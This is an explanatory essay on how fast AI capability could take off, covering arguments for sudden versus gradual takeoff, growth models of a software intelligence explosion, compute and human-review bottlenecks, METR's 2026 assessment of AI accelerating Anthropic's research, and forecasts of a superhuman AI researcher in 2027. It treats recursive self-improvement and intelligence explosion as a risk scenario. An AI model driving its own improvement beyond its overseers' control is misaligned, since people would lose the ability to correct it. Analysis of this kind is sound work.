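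Another argument for a sudden takeoff compares AI to a steam locomotive that is missing a valve. People can push the locomotive at walking pace. Once they fit the valve, it accelerates to 100 kilometres an hour without ever running steadily at 20. Similarly, a system with 95% of what AGI requires might be unable to do any research by itself.

Small networks contain mechanisms that are useless until all their parts are in place, such as the induction circuit. One missing part could plausibly hold back a larger system too. But this doesn't show that AI research depends on such a part, or that developers would add it in one step.

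Christiano replies that worse, partly working versions come first. Steam engines fit this pattern, since the early ones were inefficient pumps that inventors improved for a long time before one could usefully move its own weight. He expects AI's performance at AI research to improve gradually too, and adds an argument about timing. Suppose human researchers make one unit of progress a year, while AI working alone would make 0.1 units, then 0.2, then 0.4. When AI's contribution reaches 1, the overall pace has only doubled. For AI to contribute 100 units as soon as it overtakes people, its research ability would have to increase a hundredfold between one system and the next. Feedback can't cause that first jump, because until then AI has contributed little.

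Yudkowsky's side answers that a partly working version may exist too briefly to be a useful warning. In Chicago, an almost critical pile existed only about an hour before the critical one. And the first atomic bombs were crude compared with later ones but still dangerous.

Both sides could be partly right. If AI does 90% of researchers' work at 100 times human speed and people do the rest at the usual speed, the work as a whole goes about nine times as fast. Automating the last tenth raises that to 100 times. So partly working versions come first, as Christiano expects, but the last missing skill still brings an elevenfold gain. If that skill appeared abruptly during training, a narrow jump in capability could greatly speed up research.

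### Learning how to learn

The feedback could also happen inside a single model. On this view, general intelligence is a threshold beyond which a model improves how it learns, without anyone rewriting its code.

The usual illustration is two schoolchildren, one with slightly more curiosity and slightly better judgement. At ten they score 100% and 98% on the same test. But the first child reads more, chooses better books and gets more out of them, so by the end of university the gap in their abilities is large. If one learner's ability grows by 15% a year and the other's by 10%, then after twenty years the first has improved 16-fold and the second about sevenfold.

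A model trained on the internet has access to a vast amount of advice about how to think, much of it useless. The model gains little from this advice unless it can tell good from bad. If it can do so even slightly better than chance, it improves a little, which makes it better at judging advice. This is the k argument again, applied to a model's thoughts instead of research projects. The threshold for this feedback could be sharp, but the case for that rests mainly on intuitions about people, such as the intuition that a thousand years of reading would help copies of a bright 19-year-old much more than copies of a 12-year-old.

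Of the feedback arguments, this one comes closest to relying on transitions during training and most directly predicts a discontinuity. A model could cross the threshold partway through a training run and finish far more capable than its predecessor.

The evidence from small networks supports only the first step of this argument, the sudden jump in capability. When induction heads form, a model abruptly gains a new way to learn from its prompt. But in the experiments by Olsson and colleagues, in-context learning then levelled off instead of leading to a series of ever better ways to learn. A network that groks addition has even less room to improve, because it has already solved its only task.

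### When do returns to research sustain themselves?

The chain reaction analogy leaves out two features of research. A better research tool can keep helping for years, whereas a neutron splits at most one atom. But later improvements tend to be harder to find. Researchers study which effect is stronger using models of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software while the supply of chips stays fixed.

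*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains the usual model, which comes from the economist Charles Jones's theory of growth. Let A be the level of technology and L the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where δ is researchers' productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is positive, and is higher when new ideas get harder to find more quickly.

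Tom Davidson and colleagues apply this to AI that can do research as well as a person, with A as the efficiency of its software. Doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L equals the amount of compute, C, multiplied by A. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If λ equals β, efficiency grows exponentially. Each doubling takes less time than the last if λ is larger, and more time if β is larger.

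Suppose the first doubling takes six months. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the second takes 5.2 months and the tenth takes 1.7, and the infinite series of doublings would finish in just under four years. With the values swapped, the second doubling takes 6.9 months and the tenth takes about 21. As with k, growth is similar at first on both sides of the threshold, and the curve has no break in either case.

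An efficiency explosion is also narrower than an intelligence explosion, because it produces more AI researchers rather than cleverer ones. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

The same paper argues that growth towards infinity at a finite date is harder to achieve than these models imply, because each round of the feedback loop takes time. Suppose each new system takes at least a month to build, and successive systems are 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times as capable as the ones before. Capability then rises 32,768-fold in five months at the earliest. That is very fast, but capability still can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the time per system shrinks towards zero. The paper also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, for example when dA/dt is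 proportional to A × log A.

Whether λ exceeds β is hard to check, because researchers have to estimate both exponents from past human research, during which labour, compute and experience all grew together. The returns could also change once AI does most of the research.

### Experiments, chips and code review

In a worked example, Davidson supposed that by the time AGI arrives, doubling software efficiency might take 4 million researcher-years. A hundred million AI researchers could supply that in weeks. A sceptic would answer that the AIs would soon run out of useful work while waiting for experiments and training runs to finish.

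Economists have a standard formula for inputs that limit each other. With labour L and compute K both starting at 1 and given equal weight, it is

research output = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A negative ρ means that extra labour can't fully make up for a shortage of compute. Davidson's 2023 report used a value of −0.5, taken from the parts of the economy that seemed most similar. If compute stays at 1, the formula gives these figures:

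| Research labour | Research output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 9.2 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 3.3 |
| unlimited | 4 |

This greatly weakens the engine argument. Automating the last tenth of researchers' work still raises their labour from about 9 to 100, but it raises research output by less than half. The ceiling of four depends on the equal weights and on a value of ρ from outside AI research, so it is only illustrative. Better software could also raise the ceiling by letting researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

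People can be a bottleneck too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human review had become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. Anthropic called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process exposes the next slowest part.

In an analysis of how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers, Thomas Kwa considers the case in which work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If that work originally took half of their time, even instant coding could at most double their useful output. A commenter added that easier coding might let a team test more ideas without making it better at finding good ones. So the amount of code a company writes is a poor measure of how fast its research is progressing.

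### How much is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

The best direct evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

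METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica reports that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The lack of an obvious bottleneck counts against the low ceiling in the table, but outsiders can't check this finding because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

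Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its research Claude leads, as part of *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervise. The share was 26% in August 2026, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), up from below 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026).

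Gradual improvement could produce the jump from under 1% to 26% in six months, because "leading" is a threshold that many tasks could cross at about the same time. Claude was already at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, and ran none of it with full autonomy. That is much closer to Christiano's partly working versions than to an engine that does nothing until its last part is in place. One weakness of the measurement is that Claude investigated how each of the about 15,000 tasks on Anthropic's list was done, and another copy of Claude rated the level of automation.

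If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest went at its old speed, the whole would go 1.35 times as fast. AI's share of the acceleration METR estimates is larger, a factor of roughly 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). So if both estimates are right, AI must also help considerably with work that people still lead. If compute limits research as in the table, researchers' labour would have to be about 3.5 times as productive to give an overall speed-up of 1.7.

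Feedback can therefore become substantial before full automation. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

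Unreleased models are further evidence against a single jump. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest one step at Mythos Preview, but that a single step no longer fits once the recent internal models are included. Including those models also raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

### Forecasts for 2027

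The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded to METR's assessment within days. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than only the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters all now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

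Their methods give a range of dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold AI speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's judgement about what research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much staff say AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |

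A simple model by Davidson predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. Critics doubt the returns to research that the model assumes.

These forecasts don't use grokking or any other result from small networks. Most extend curves that are already rising, so they predict fast, continuous growth. Only the full model and Davidson's include the feedback explicitly, and several of the others leave out any further acceleration from automation.

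The forecasters were nevertheless badly surprised. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. They don't yet know where the model went wrong. Such a large surprise within three months shows that smooth growth may give forecasters little warning, but it is weak evidence of a discontinuity, because the model may have assumed too little automation.

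One of their calculations also assumes that AI was speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May. The extra speed from AI would then have grown from 0.2 to 0.7 times the old pace by November, doubling about every 3.3 months. If it kept doubling at that rate for another year, progress would be almost ten times as fast as before AI began to help. Two uncertain points are a poor basis for a forecast, but they illustrate how quickly progress could accelerate along a smooth trend.

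Fast enough growth can even count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a few years. If a century's progress took five years, technology would advance at 20 times its old rate, and two systems released seven months apart would differ by nearly 12 years of progress at the old rate. The old trend would have predicted only seven months of that progress, so the newer system would be about 11 years ahead of the trend, enough to pass the ten-year threshold. A forecaster who had kept updating the trend might see no jump.
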